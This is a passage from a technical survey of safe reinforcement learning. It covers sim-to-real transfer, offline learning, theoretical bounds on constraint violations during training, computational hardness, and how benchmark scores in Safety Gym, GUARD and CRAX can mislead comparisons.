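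The main experiments covered five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the prior. SOOPER kept its measured cost within the limit throughout training on all five, with five runs per task. It performed at least as well as every other method that stayed within the limit. Each cost measurement was an average over 128 episodes, so individual episodes may have exceeded the limit.

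On the real race car, SOOPER started from a policy trained in a simulator. Over five runs, it roughly doubled that policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. A second test on the car replaced the simulator with about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the cost again stayed within the limit. The recordings were collected by the same simulator-trained policy, so the second test still depended on having a safe policy first.

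The prior also speeds up learning. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in PointGoal, which makes it harder to find, and gave SOOPER a prior trained on the larger goal. With a hand-written backup that only braked, the robot also stayed within the limit but learned more slowly. Policies trained from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes.

Vignola and colleagues later found that SBSRL earned more reward than SOOPER on simulated tasks, and both methods stayed within the limit. The two teams share members and used the same race car and similar code, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

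### From simulation to a real robot

An agent trained in a simulator can have accidents without causing real harm. The trained policy can still fail on a real robot if the simulator's friction or motor strength is inaccurate. A common precaution is domain randomisation, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties.

Ordinary domain randomisation optimises the average over these versions of the simulator. Suppose a policy has a cost of 10 in nine simulators and 100 in the tenth. Its average cost is 19, which satisfies a limit of 25, but if the real robot resembles the tenth simulator, the policy's cost will be four times the limit.

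*SPiDR* (2025), by Yarden As, Chengrui Qu and colleagues, makes training more pessimistic. According to Wendl and colleagues, who used it to train the priors for their simulated tasks, it adds a penalty to the cost wherever the randomised simulators predict different next states. If half of them predict that a car will skid in a fast turn and the other half predict that it will grip the road, the turn gets a higher cost even if no simulated car hits anything, so the policy learns to slow down.

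On two real robotic platforms, *SPiDR* satisfied the safety constraints without further learning and substantially outperformed the other methods in safety and reward. All violations during training happened in simulation. The method doesn't need a safe policy to start from, but the simulators must vary enough to represent the real robot. If they all leave out the same effect, such as play in a worn steering joint, their predictions will agree and the penalty will be small where it is needed.

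SPiDR also stops learning once the robot is in use, so the policy keeps any unnecessary caution. SOOPER can start from such a policy and become less cautious as real data arrive.

### Learning from logged data

Offline safe reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and costs. The agent takes no actions during training, so it causes no violations. Harm can still occur while the data is being collected or once the policy is in use.

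In offline learning, the main danger is an action that the data do not contain. Suppose every driver in a log brakes when a pedestrian steps onto the road. With no example of accelerating in that situation, the cost critic could predict that accelerating has zero cost. If it does, a policy trained for high reward at low predicted cost will favour accelerating. An online agent would try the action and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the actions in the data, or assign pessimistic values to unfamiliar ones.

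DSRL, which Zuxin Liu and colleagues released in 2023, is a standard collection of datasets for comparing such methods. It covers 38 simulated tasks, including Safety-Gymnasium navigation and driving, and records a cost as well as a reward for each step. The data contain both safe and unsafe episodes, so an agent can learn from examples of what leads to a violation. The unsafe episodes did no damage because they were simulated, but a hospital or a car manufacturer may have few records of serious accidents and cannot create more on purpose.

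A world model can also learn from logged data. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) trains a driving policy on journeys that such a model generates, together with estimates of how safe they are. The policy can then practise situations that are not in the log, but the model's predictions become less reliable there.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that the agent should never visit an unsafe state during training, even to collect data. The method starts from a behaviour policy that stays in safe states but is random enough to try different actions. This policy can be a hand-written controller with added noise or a network that imitates recordings of safe behaviour, and it does not have to perform well.

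Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value of the next state s′ as the largest Q(s′,a) over all actions, including actions that the agent has never tried. Lim and colleagues replace this maximum by

λ ln Σₐ π_b(a|s′) exp(Q(s′,a)/λ)

Here π_b is the behaviour policy, slightly smoothed so that no action has zero probability, and λ, which is not a Lagrange multiplier, sets how closely the learner must follow it. Suppose a familiar action has probability 0.99 and a value of 5, while an untried action has probability 0.01 and a mistaken value of 8. The ordinary maximum is 8. At λ = 1 the new formula gives 5.17, which passes much less of the error to earlier states.

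The learned policy chooses actions in proportion to π_b(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ). In this example, it still takes the untried action 17% of the time at λ = 1 and 3% at λ = 3. Unfamiliar actions become less likely but remain possible, so safe training does not guarantee a safe final policy.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks. In FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes, it learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning did from the same safe behaviour policy. In CartPole, where a tilt of more than 9° counted as unsafe, its policies generally tilted the pole less than those of six other methods with similar returns. However, the method became too cautious and performed poorly with continuous actions and a behaviour policy learned from recordings. Lim and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy avoids unsafe states, but acknowledge that in practice it may enter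 them with a small probability. They do not report how often it did so during training.

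## What can be proved about violations during learning?

The theorems for ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER guarantee safe learning for an agent that already has a safe policy or can find one with its models. CPO's guarantee covers one update at a time. For problems with finitely many states and actions, researchers have bounded the total violation over a whole training run, including for agents that start without a safe policy.

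### Weak and strong violation

Suppose an agent trains for K episodes and follows policy πₖ in episode k. Its reward regret is the return it loses compared with the best feasible policy π*:

Σₖ ( J_r(π*) − J_r(πₖ) )

There are two ways to total the violations:

weak violation = Σₖ ( J_c(πₖ) − d )

strong violation = Σₖ max(0, J_c(πₖ) − d)

In the weak sum, episodes below the limit offset episodes above it, while the strong sum includes only the excess. In the one-state example, a Lagrangian method with a large step size repeats a cycle of one risky round with cost 1 and three safe rounds with cost 0. The limit is 0.25, so the weak violation per cycle is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, but the strong violation grows by 0.75 per cycle. Reward regret doesn't reveal the violations either, because the risky round earns 1.5 more than the best feasible policy and each safe round earns 0.5 less, which also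 sums to zero over a cycle.

A bound is useful if it grows more slowly than K, because the average violation per episode then tends to zero. If the strong violation is at most √K, it is at most 1,000 after a million episodes. At most 1,000 of those episodes (0.1%) can have used a policy whose expected cost exceeded the limit by 1 or more. A weak bound of the same size would allow half of all episodes to be unsafe. Both measures use each policy's expected cost, so individual episodes can exceed the limit by chance when the strong violation is zero.

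### Optimistic exploration

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) proved bounds of both kinds in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Their algorithm OptCMDP counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state and uses the counts to calculate confidence intervals for the rewards, costs and transition probabilities. Before every episode, it finds the policy with the highest return under the most favourable values in these intervals.

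Suppose the limit is 25 and the data place a route's cost between 22 and 30. OptCMDP uses the lower bound, 22, so it allows the route. If the true cost is 30, the episode exceeds the limit by 5, but it produces data that narrow the interval.

The proof uses this optimism. With high probability the true values lie inside the intervals, so the algorithm never rules out the best feasible policy, and the policy it chooses looks at least as good. Any true loss of reward or excess cost is therefore no larger than the estimation error. The error for an action shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n visits, and adding such errors over K episodes gives a total of order √K, since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is about 2√K. Because the estimation error limits the excess cost of each episode separately, OptCMDP's strong violation is also of order √K, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the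 size of the problem.

OptCMDP solves a large linear program before every episode. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the program has on the order of a billion variables. A variant that expresses all the uncertainty as a bonus on rewards and costs needs about a million variables, but its bound has a larger constant term.

Efroni and colleagues also analysed two Lagrangian algorithms that need less computation because they replace the linear program with ordinary dynamic programming. They could prove only weak bounds of order √K for these algorithms. They suspected that this limitation came from the algorithms rather than the proof, because the standard theory of such updates guarantees convergence only for the average of all the policies.

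### Making the last policy converge

People who train neural networks normally deploy the last policy or one saved during training. A theorem about the average of all policies applies only if the user stores every policy and draws one at random for each episode. In the one-state cycle, no single policy is as good as this mixture. Averaging the networks' weights does not help, because the averaged network can behave unlike any of the originals.

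A method has last-iterate convergence if the newest policy itself approaches the best return and the cost limits. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, achieve this by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

J_r − λ(J_c − d) + τ( entropy of π + λ²/2 )

The entropy is higher when the policy's choices are more random, and τ is a small positive number. The multiplier update becomes

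λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_c − d)

with λ held between zero and a maximum. The multiplier now decays slightly in every round, which supplies some of the friction that the one-state example otherwise lacks.

The extra terms give the modified problem a single solution. In the proof, each round multiplies the distance to that solution by about 1 − ητ, plus an error that stays small when the step size η is small. The solution is slightly wrong for the original problem, because it has J_c = d + τλ. In the one-state example with τ = 0.01, the agent takes the risky action 27% of the time instead of 25%. A smaller τ reduces this bias but slows convergence. Müller and colleagues prove that, with a known model, on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ rounds are enough to come within ε of the optimum and of every limit, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 1,024.

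They prove that when the agent must also learn the model, the strong violation and the strong reward regret are both at most of order K^0.93. This was the first such bound for a primal-dual method, and it answered a question Efroni and colleagues had left open. The guarantee improves very slowly with more episodes. Cutting the bound on average violation to a tenth takes 100 times as many episodes at a √K rate, but more than 100 trillion times as many at K^0.93.

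The method did better in simulation than the bound suggests. Müller and colleagues generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps, in which high rewards tended to conflict with the constraint. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm oscillated and kept breaking the limit as training went on. Changing its learning rate altered the frequency of the oscillations but not their size, whereas the modified algorithm damped them. The ordinary algorithm had the better weak regret, so using that measure alone would have favoured the less safe method. The runs used hand-picked settings because those in the theorem take very many episodes to show any benefit.

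### Zero violation with a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the agent a policy π⁰ whose cost c⁰ is known and strictly below the limit, to avoid violations from the first episode onward.

Their algorithm OptPess-LP is optimistic about rewards but pessimistic about costs. It assumes that the route with a cost between 22 and 30 costs 30, and rejects it because the limit is 25. Early in training, even π⁰ can look unsafe by this standard, so the agent runs π⁰ until its pessimistic cost falls below (d + c⁰)/2, which is 15 when c⁰ = 5. After that, the agent chooses the policy with the highest optimistic return among those with a pessimistic cost of at most 25. With high probability, every policy it uses meets the limit.

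The difficult part of the proof is to bound the lost reward, because pessimism can exclude the best feasible policy. Suppose that policy has a pessimistic cost of 35 and π⁰ has one of 10. A mixture that follows the best policy in 60% of episodes and π⁰ in the rest has a pessimistic cost of exactly 25, so the agent may use it. OptPess-LP gives uncertain actions a reward bonus large enough to make up for what this mixture loses. The bonus has to be larger when π⁰ is closer to the limit, and the resulting reward regret is of order

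H³ √(S³AK) / (d − c⁰)

for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) report in *DOPE* that OptPess-LP performs badly in practice because it keeps using the safe policy for very long periods. Their algorithm, DOPE, also chooses the most favourable transition model that fits the data. That choice would be dangerous on its own, so DOPE makes the penalty on uncertain costs large enough to cover the difference between the chosen model and the true one. DOPE keeps the guarantee of zero violation and improves the regret bound by a factor of √S.

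In one test, a base station streams media to a device that can store up to 20 packets. The agent tries to keep the device from running out of packets, but may use the fast service in at most 5 of 10 steps on average; the safe policy uses it in 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theoretical upper bound on the number of episodes spent on the safe policy before exploring is about 46 million for OptPess-LP and 550,000 for DOPE. Over 20 runs, neither algorithm violated the limit, while OptCMDP violated it substantially. DOPE's regret began to level off during the test, while OptPess-LP's kept growing linearly.

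Liu, Zhou and colleagues also consider an agent that knows the cost c⁰ of some safe policy but not the policy itself. Their second algorithm tightens the limit at first, then reduces the tightening roughly in proportion to 1/√k. Its total weak violation stays below a constant however long training continues, but this does not bound the strong violation. If the limit is 25, for example, 100 episodes at a cost of 35 followed by 1,000 at 24 have a weak violation of zero and a strong violation of 1,000.

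The table leaves out logarithms and factors that do not depend on K.

| Algorithm | Main assumption | Total violation | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | a feasible policy exists | √K | strong |
| Lagrangian methods of Efroni and colleagues | Slater's condition | √K | weak |
| Method of Müller and colleagues | Slater's condition | K^0.93 | strong |
| Second algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues | c⁰ is known | constant | weak |
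| OptPess-LP and DOPE | π⁰ and c⁰ are known | 0 | strong |

### How much data does a feasible policy need?

If violations during training do no harm, the designer may care only about how much data the agent needs to find a good final policy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, answer this for an agent with a simulator that can start from any state and action. They distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy may fall short of the best return by ε and exceed the cost limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, it may still lose ε in return but must meet the limit. With a discount factor γ, the number of samples is of order

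relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

where ζ is Slater's margin, the distance between the limit and the lowest cost that any policy can achieve.

The relaxed rate is the same as for a problem with no constraint. Strict feasibility multiplies it by 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², where ζ is the margin. At γ = 0.99, with discounted costs between 0 and 100, a margin of 10 requires 100 times as many samples and a margin of 1 requires 10,000 times as many. The number of samples required grows without limit as the margin approaches zero.

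The algorithm samples every action in every state equally often, builds a model from the results and solves the constrained problem in that model. To ensure that the policy meets the true limit, it tightens the limit in the model by some amount Δ. This lowers the best return by at most λ*Δ, and the optimal multiplier λ* can be as large as about 1/((1 − γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε, the algorithm must keep Δ near ε(1 − γ)ζ and therefore estimate costs to that precision. Replacing ε with this smaller error in the relaxed rate gives the strict rate. Vaswani and colleagues also constructed problems in which no algorithm can do better, apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

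The algorithm returns a mixture of all the policies it computed. For relaxed feasibility with γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the theory requires on the order of 100 million policies.

A robot has to reach each state by acting, so a simulator that can jump to any state is a strong assumption. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) drops this assumption and has the agent learn from ordinary episodes of H steps. The agent needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility. These rates correspond to those with a simulator, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

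The main obstacle was that the agent chooses its policy with the same data that it uses to estimate the policy's value, so the errors are not independent. Liu, Li and Yang update the model only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, which happens at most about 20 times per pair in a million episodes. They also round the multiplier to a fixed grid. Together, these steps leave far fewer possible combinations of data and policy for the proof to cover. "Zero violation" here describes the policy that the algorithm returns. For violations during learning, the paper bounds only the weak measure.

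Other recent work extends the theory to different problems:

- *Several limits.* *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines Slater's margin by the tightest constraint. A policy with margins of 10 and 1 counts as 1, so one with margins of 4 and 4 is better.
- *Tasks without episodes.* *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) considers the long-run average reward and cost per step. Its bound for strict feasibility also grows as 1/ζ².
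- *Function approximation.* *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies both kinds of feasibility in problems with a linear structure, again with a simulator.

### Which constrained problems are hard to compute?

Even with a perfect model, some constrained problems take too long to solve. A linear program finds the best randomised policy under limits on average cost in time polynomial in the problem's size. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) describes requirements that make the problem harder. If the policy must be deterministic, a single limit on average cost makes the problem NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it and most researchers expect that none exists. With two limits, even finding a deterministic policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. Problems with chance constraints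 or almost-sure budgets are NP-hard even when the policy may randomise.

The reason is a similarity to the knapsack problem. Suppose a robot passes 30 crates, each with its own value and weight, and can carry 50 kg. There are about a billion possible selections. The problem becomes easy if the limit applies only to the average load, because the robot can then take a crate in half of its episodes. This doesn't help if every load must stay below 50 kg, because the crate adds its full weight whenever the robot takes it.

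Allowing a policy to exceed the limit slightly makes the problem much easier to solve. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) showed this for a budget that the running total may not exceed at any step. McMahan's *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gave an efficient approximation for deterministic policies under one constraint on the average cost, the cost of every episode or the running total. The 2025 algorithm also handles chance constraints and combinations of different kinds of limit. Its policy achieves at least as much reward as the best feasible policy and exceeds each limit by at most ε. For a chance constraint, the policy may exceed both the budget and the permitted probability by up to ε.

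For a limit on average cost, the agent divides a budget b among the possible next states, much as the probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues divides a risk budget:

c(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) b(s′) ≤ b

If the budget is 25 and an action costs 1 and leads to two equally likely states, the agent can assign those states budgets of 30 and 18, since 1 + 30/2 + 18/2 = 25. There are too many possible divisions to check each one, so the algorithm rounds budgets to a grid and processes the next states one at a time.

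A polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. With one constraint, the bound on running time grows as H⁷S⁶A/ε³, which is around 10¹⁸ operations for a problem as small as the media-streaming task with ε = 0.1. The exponents also rise with each additional constraint. McMahan proved that if the number of constraints grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy within ε of every limit is NP-hard.

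### Which assumptions fail for neural networks?

Most of these proofs rely on counting visits to each state. In PointGoal, the robot practically never sees the same observation twice, so every count would stay at zero or one and the confidence intervals would never narrow. OptCMDP would keep assigning low costs to unfamiliar actions, and DOPE would never stop using its safe policy.

Linear models don't need visit counts for each state and action, because they estimate a limited number of weights on features that the designer fixes in advance. A neural network learns its features during training, and no comparable confidence interval is known to contain the true cost. A common substitute is to measure how much several networks disagree, but their estimates can all be wrong in the same way.

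The Lagrangian proofs also depend on exact calculations. Vaswani and colleagues compute the best policy in the model for each multiplier, and Müller and colleagues evaluate each policy exactly in their estimated model. PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps using a critic's noisy estimates, and may not find the best policy for a given multiplier. A user can add an entropy bonus and a slowly decaying multiplier to PPO-Lagrangian, but the K^0.93 bound would not apply.

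The assumption of a known safe policy is easier to satisfy. An engineer can estimate the cost of a cautious controller by running it many times, whether or not it is a neural network. That estimate makes the controller a sound fallback, but it does not certify any other policy. OptPess-LP and DOPE still need valid confidence intervals to decide which new policies are safe to try.

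## How is constraint satisfaction measured, and which comparisons can be trusted?

Proofs about safe learning rarely apply to neural networks, so researchers mostly compare constrained algorithms by experiment. They use benchmark suites, which are shared collections of simulated tasks that return a reward and a cost. An algorithm's rank can depend on the suite, the cost limit and how researchers turn training runs into scores.

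### The benchmark suites

Safety Gym, released in 2019, combines three robots with three tasks. The robots are Point; Car, which has two independently driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs and twelve controls. The tasks are moving to goals (Goal), pressing a series of buttons (Button) and pushing a box to goals (Push). Each of the nine combinations has three levels. Level 0 contains nothing dangerous, so researchers can check whether an algorithm learns the task. Levels 1 and 2 add hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins, and make up the suite's 18 constrained environments.

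Ray and colleagues randomized the layout in every episode but did not reserve separate kinds of layout for testing. In their experiments, a step costs 1 if it involves any unsafe contact and 0 otherwise. Brushing a vase, hitting a gremlin and doing both at once all cost 1, so the cost return counts unsafe steps but doesn't measure how serious the contact was.

Safety Gym's interface to the MuJoCo physics simulator lost support after 2021, and Safety-Gymnasium (2023) replaced it. Safety-Gymnasium also added a racing car, a four-legged ant, and tasks with speed limits, camera input, or several agents that each control part of one body. It retuned the Point and Car robots because the originals shook too much while moving. A PointGoal score from 2019 is therefore not directly comparable with a later one.

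*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym with a drone, robot arms and more walking robots. Its tasks include chasing moving targets and keeping them out of a protected area, and some hazards, called ghosts, pursue the robot. It has 72 predefined test environments.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) run the simulations in *CRAX* on a graphics processor. The suite has eight tasks at three levels, including a humanoid that must walk under a low ceiling and a six-legged robot that must keep some of its feet off the ground. The full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and they estimate that an equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take almost a year. Some costs grow with severity, such as how far a foot lands inside a hazard, so a cost of 25 does not always mean 25 unsafe steps. Tomilin also led HASARD (2025), the image-based suite on which Yu and colleagues tested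 their method for recalculating the multiplier.

### Scores for the final policy

Ray and colleagues report the final return J_r and the final cost return J_c. To combine tasks with different scales, they compare both with the results of unconstrained PPO on the same task:

normalised return = J_r / J_r(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c(PPO) − d)

If PPO has a cost of 48.2 and the limit is 25, PPO exceeds the limit by 23.2. A policy with a cost of 30 then has a normalised violation of 5/23.2, or 0.22. If PPO's cost were only 26, the same policy would have a normalised violation of 5. An average over many tasks can therefore depend mainly on the few where PPO only slightly exceeds the limit.

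On two of the eight easiest CRAX tasks, unconstrained PPO ends with a cost within the limit. The final costs on those two tasks therefore cannot show whether an algorithm enforces the limit, and the formula would divide by one millionth.

Wagner and colleagues use two scores that suit a cost limit of zero. The safety probability is the share of episodes without a violation, and the safe reward is the average return when episodes with a violation count as zero. On PointGoal2, the projection method CUP had an average return of 7.2, compared with 2.4 for their own method, SB-TRPO. But only 15% of CUP's episodes were free of violations, so its safe reward was 0.95, compared with 1.6 for SB-TRPO. Wagner and colleagues choose the method with the best safe reward only from those with a safety probability of at least 50%. This cutoff excludes FOCOPS, which had the highest safe reward on PointGoal2,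 2.2, but a safety probability of 34%.

### Scores for the whole training run

Ray and colleagues measure harm during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of steps. They call this choice potentially controversial, but argue that unsafe events do harm even when a policy is within its limit, and that a rate allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They admit that in a much longer run, bad behaviour early in training can have little effect on the rate because it is averaged over more steps.

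Belouadah and colleagues introduced three measures in 2026 that describe how an algorithm crosses the limit and returns. They apply to epochs, which are rounds of data collection and updating:

- Violation frequency is the share of epochs with an average cost above the limit, leaving out the first 30% of training.
- Time to safety is the number of epochs between the start of a violation and the return to feasibility.
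- Reward preservation compares returns to show how much performance the policy keeps while it recovers. A value near 1 indicates little loss.

These measures complement each other. An algorithm that breaks the limit every second epoch always recovers within one epoch, but its violation frequency is 50%. Belouadah and colleagues found that their own method, CSPO, took an average of 4.2 epochs to recover on HalfCheetah where the cost responded weakly to changes in the network, and 7.5 where it responded strongly. Reward preservation was 1.04 and 1.00, respectively.

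Tomilin and colleagues instead measure the size of the excess over all of training:

cumulative violation = average over training of max(0, J_c − d) / d

Two invented training runs show how these measures differ. Both have 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of 25. In run A, all 1,000 episodes have a cost of 25. In run B, the first 100 episodes have a cost of 160 each, and the next 900 have a cost of 10 each. The last column extends run B to 10,000 episodes, with a cost of 10 for each added episode.

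| Measure | Run A | Run B | Run B, continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost return | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.0115 |
| Episodes over the limit | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Total cost in excess of the limit | 0 | 13,500 | 13,500 |
| Cumulative violation | 0 | 0.54 | 0.054 |
| Violation frequency | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Runs A and B have the same cost rate, although run A never exceeds the limit and run B starts at more than six times the limit. Continuing run B cuts its cost rate by more than half and its cumulative violation to a tenth, but the early harm has still happened. Violation frequency excludes that harm because it leaves out the first 30% of training. The total excess, which theorists call strong violation, includes the early harm and does not shrink as training continues. If the agent learns on a real machine, the total excess is the most informative number in the table.

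Final scores in published comparisons can also hide differences in how much algorithms violate a limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured cumulative violation for four algorithms on the CRAX task in which a humanoid must obey a speed limit. All four ended within the limit, but three, including PPO-Lagrangian, had exceeded it during training.

### Averaging before checking the limit

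Suppose three runs of an algorithm end with costs of 10, 10 and 50. Their average is 23.3, which satisfies a limit of 25, but one policy has twice the permitted cost. Ray and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating each run's violation before averaging. They normalise each violation by dividing it by PPO's. If PPO has a cost of 48.2, its violation is 23.2, so the three runs have normalised violations of 0, 0 and 1.08, which average 0.36.

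Averaging over tasks also hides violations. Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained algorithms kept their average costs within the limit on the speed-limit tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian's costs on the six single-agent tasks average 0.98 times the limit. But its cost on the humanoid task was 2.38 times the limit, and low costs on the ant and other robots brought the average down.

Belouadah and colleagues use the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the values. This prevents a few unusual runs from dominating an average return. But for costs, the highest quarter may be the violations that matter most. If six cost measurements are 20 and two are 100, the mean is 40 and the interquartile mean is 20.

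### Does a cost of 25.2 break a limit of 25?

Many tables treat a cost just above the limit as a failure. On PointButton, Belouadah and colleagues measured these results, with 95% confidence intervals for the cost:

| Method | Return | Cost | Verdict at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 9.05 | 24.1 ± 4.7 | meets it |
| APPO | 9.01 | 25.2 ± 0.5 | breaks it |

The returns are almost equal, and both intervals include 25, so either method's true cost could be above or below it. PPO-Lagrangian's cost could plausibly be as high as 28.8, while APPO's is unlikely to exceed 25.7. A user who can tolerate a small excess but not a large one might reasonably prefer APPO, even though it ranks lower under the strict rule.

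### A ranking that flips

Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained algorithms and ordinary PPO on all eight CRAX tasks at three levels, which gives 24 environments. An algorithm wins an environment if it has the highest return among the algorithms with a cost below 25.

| Algorithm | Environments won | Share of environments within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
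| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID control | 1 | 79% |

P3O ranks first by number of wins but fourth by compliance, while PPO-Lagrangian ranks first by compliance and ties for fourth by wins. Wins are more useful to someone who can train several algorithms on a task and discard the unsafe policies. Someone who has to choose an algorithm before seeing the task has more reason to look at compliance.

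In the 2019 Safety Gym results, averaged over all 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian has a lower normalised cost rate than TRPO-Lagrangian but a higher normalised violation. PPO-Lagrangian therefore incurred less cost over the whole of training, while TRPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the cost limit by less. The ranking on violation also depends on the robot. TRPO-Lagrangian has the lower violation on the Point tasks (0.014 against 0.054), and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower violation on the Car tasks (0.004 against 0.022).

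### The final policy, the best one or the worst one

Researchers may report results for the last policy of a run or for the best one that appeared during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) showed that this choice can reverse a ranking in ordinary reinforcement learning on Atari games. A published comparison had placed the algorithm CURL above another, DER, but it used CURL's maximum scores and DER's final scores. DER did better when both were scored the same way.

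Selecting the best policy is even riskier when the score is a cost. Suppose a run produces 20 policies that all have a true cost of 30, and each measurement has a standard error of 7. The lowest measured cost will be about 17 on average, so an unsafe policy will usually appear to meet a limit of 25.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. The researchers trained each method ten times and chose one policy from each run using ten-episode tests. They then evaluated each chosen policy on 1,000 episodes. Besides averages, they reported the largest violation in any episode and the lowest safety rate of any run. If nine policies are always safe and the tenth is safe in 80% of episodes, the overall rate is 98%, but the lowest rate, 80%, shows that one run produced a much more dangerous policy.

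### How many runs are enough?

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per environment, and many later studies use five runs. Tomilin and colleagues tested how reliable results from so few runs are by training every algorithm 20 times on the eight easiest CRAX tasks. With two runs, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average score. It shrank to ±40% with three runs and ±22% with five, then narrowed slowly. An average score of 20 from three runs would have an interval of roughly 12 to 28.

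A narrow interval from three runs can also be a coincidence. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three runs than with 20 because the first three happened to give similar results. Tomilin and colleagues chose ten runs, which left intervals of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Even a 5% interval around a cost of 24 extends above 25.

An average over runs can also describe a policy that no run produced. On the Hopper speed-limit task, Wagner and colleagues measured an average safety probability of 0.6 for TRPO-Lagrangian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across five runs. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, so most runs were probably either safe in nearly every episode or unsafe in nearly every one.

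### Tuning can decide the winner

An algorithm's settings may matter more than its method of enforcing the constraint. In the CRAX task where Point pushes a block, FOCOPS initially had higher returns than PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with PID control and P3O, whose returns were between 25 and 34. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1. This PPO setting limits changes in action probabilities and is unrelated to costs. The returns of all three algorithms rose to about 81, higher than those of FOCOPS.

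In the wider search, return depended strongly on the general settings of the learning algorithm and much less on the settings specific to safety. A new method can therefore appear better at balancing reward and cost only because its inventors tuned its basic learning algorithm more carefully. A comparison is more convincing if every method uses the same learning algorithm and gets the same number of tuning trials.

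### A limit of 25 or a limit of zero

Ray and colleagues left the cost limit to the designer of each system but used 25 in their own experiments, which has since become a convention. Wagner and colleagues object that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that using a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with an algorithm setting. Tomilin and colleagues make the limit adjustable because applications differ. They note that a car among unpredictable pedestrians may be unable to achieve perfect safety, whereas a nuclear reactor cannot tolerate any error.

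Changing the cost limit can reverse how two methods rank. On Hopper with a limit of 25, Belouadah and colleagues found that C-TRPO stayed within the limit and CPO did not. With a limit of zero, Wagner and colleagues found that both methods had almost no violations, but C-TRPO's return was 4.2 and CPO's was 880. The two studies used different code, which may explain part of the reversal. Still, C-TRPO's success at a limit of 25 would have been a poor guide to its performance at zero.

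### What GUARD found about families of algorithms

GUARD offers a more controlled comparison in one respect. Zhao, Sun and their co-workers gave every algorithm the same TRPO update and the same network, so the differences should come mainly from the safety component. All the constrained algorithms had a target cost of zero. In four environments chosen to cover simple and complex robots, the researchers found:

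- Lagrangian methods had the lowest costs overall but gave up much of the reward on complex robots.
- CPO and its variant PCPO earned returns close to unconstrained TRPO's, but were less safe on complex robots.
- Methods that correct each action, such as the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, learned safe behaviour only on simple robots. The layer's linear cost predictions became inaccurate for the ant.

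This ranking does not hold for every robot. With robot arms, the Lagrangian methods hardly learned the task, while the action-correcting methods did well on both reward and safety. Zhao and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that action-correcting methods reduce costs better than the others, which conflicts with those methods ranking last for safety in the four environments. The results for particular robots are therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

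The action-correcting methods also ran without any constraint for the first third of training, to collect data for their cost predictions. This raises their cost rate, however well they work afterwards.

Another GUARD result may come from how its scores were calculated. Most algorithms appeared to become safer when ghosts replaced fixed hazards, and the paper interprets this as resilience to harder constraints. But the scores divide each algorithm's cost by TRPO's, which rose sharply. For example, if TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 200 and another algorithm's rises from 25 to 60, the second algorithm's normalised cost falls from 0.5 to 0.3 even though its actual cost has more than doubled.

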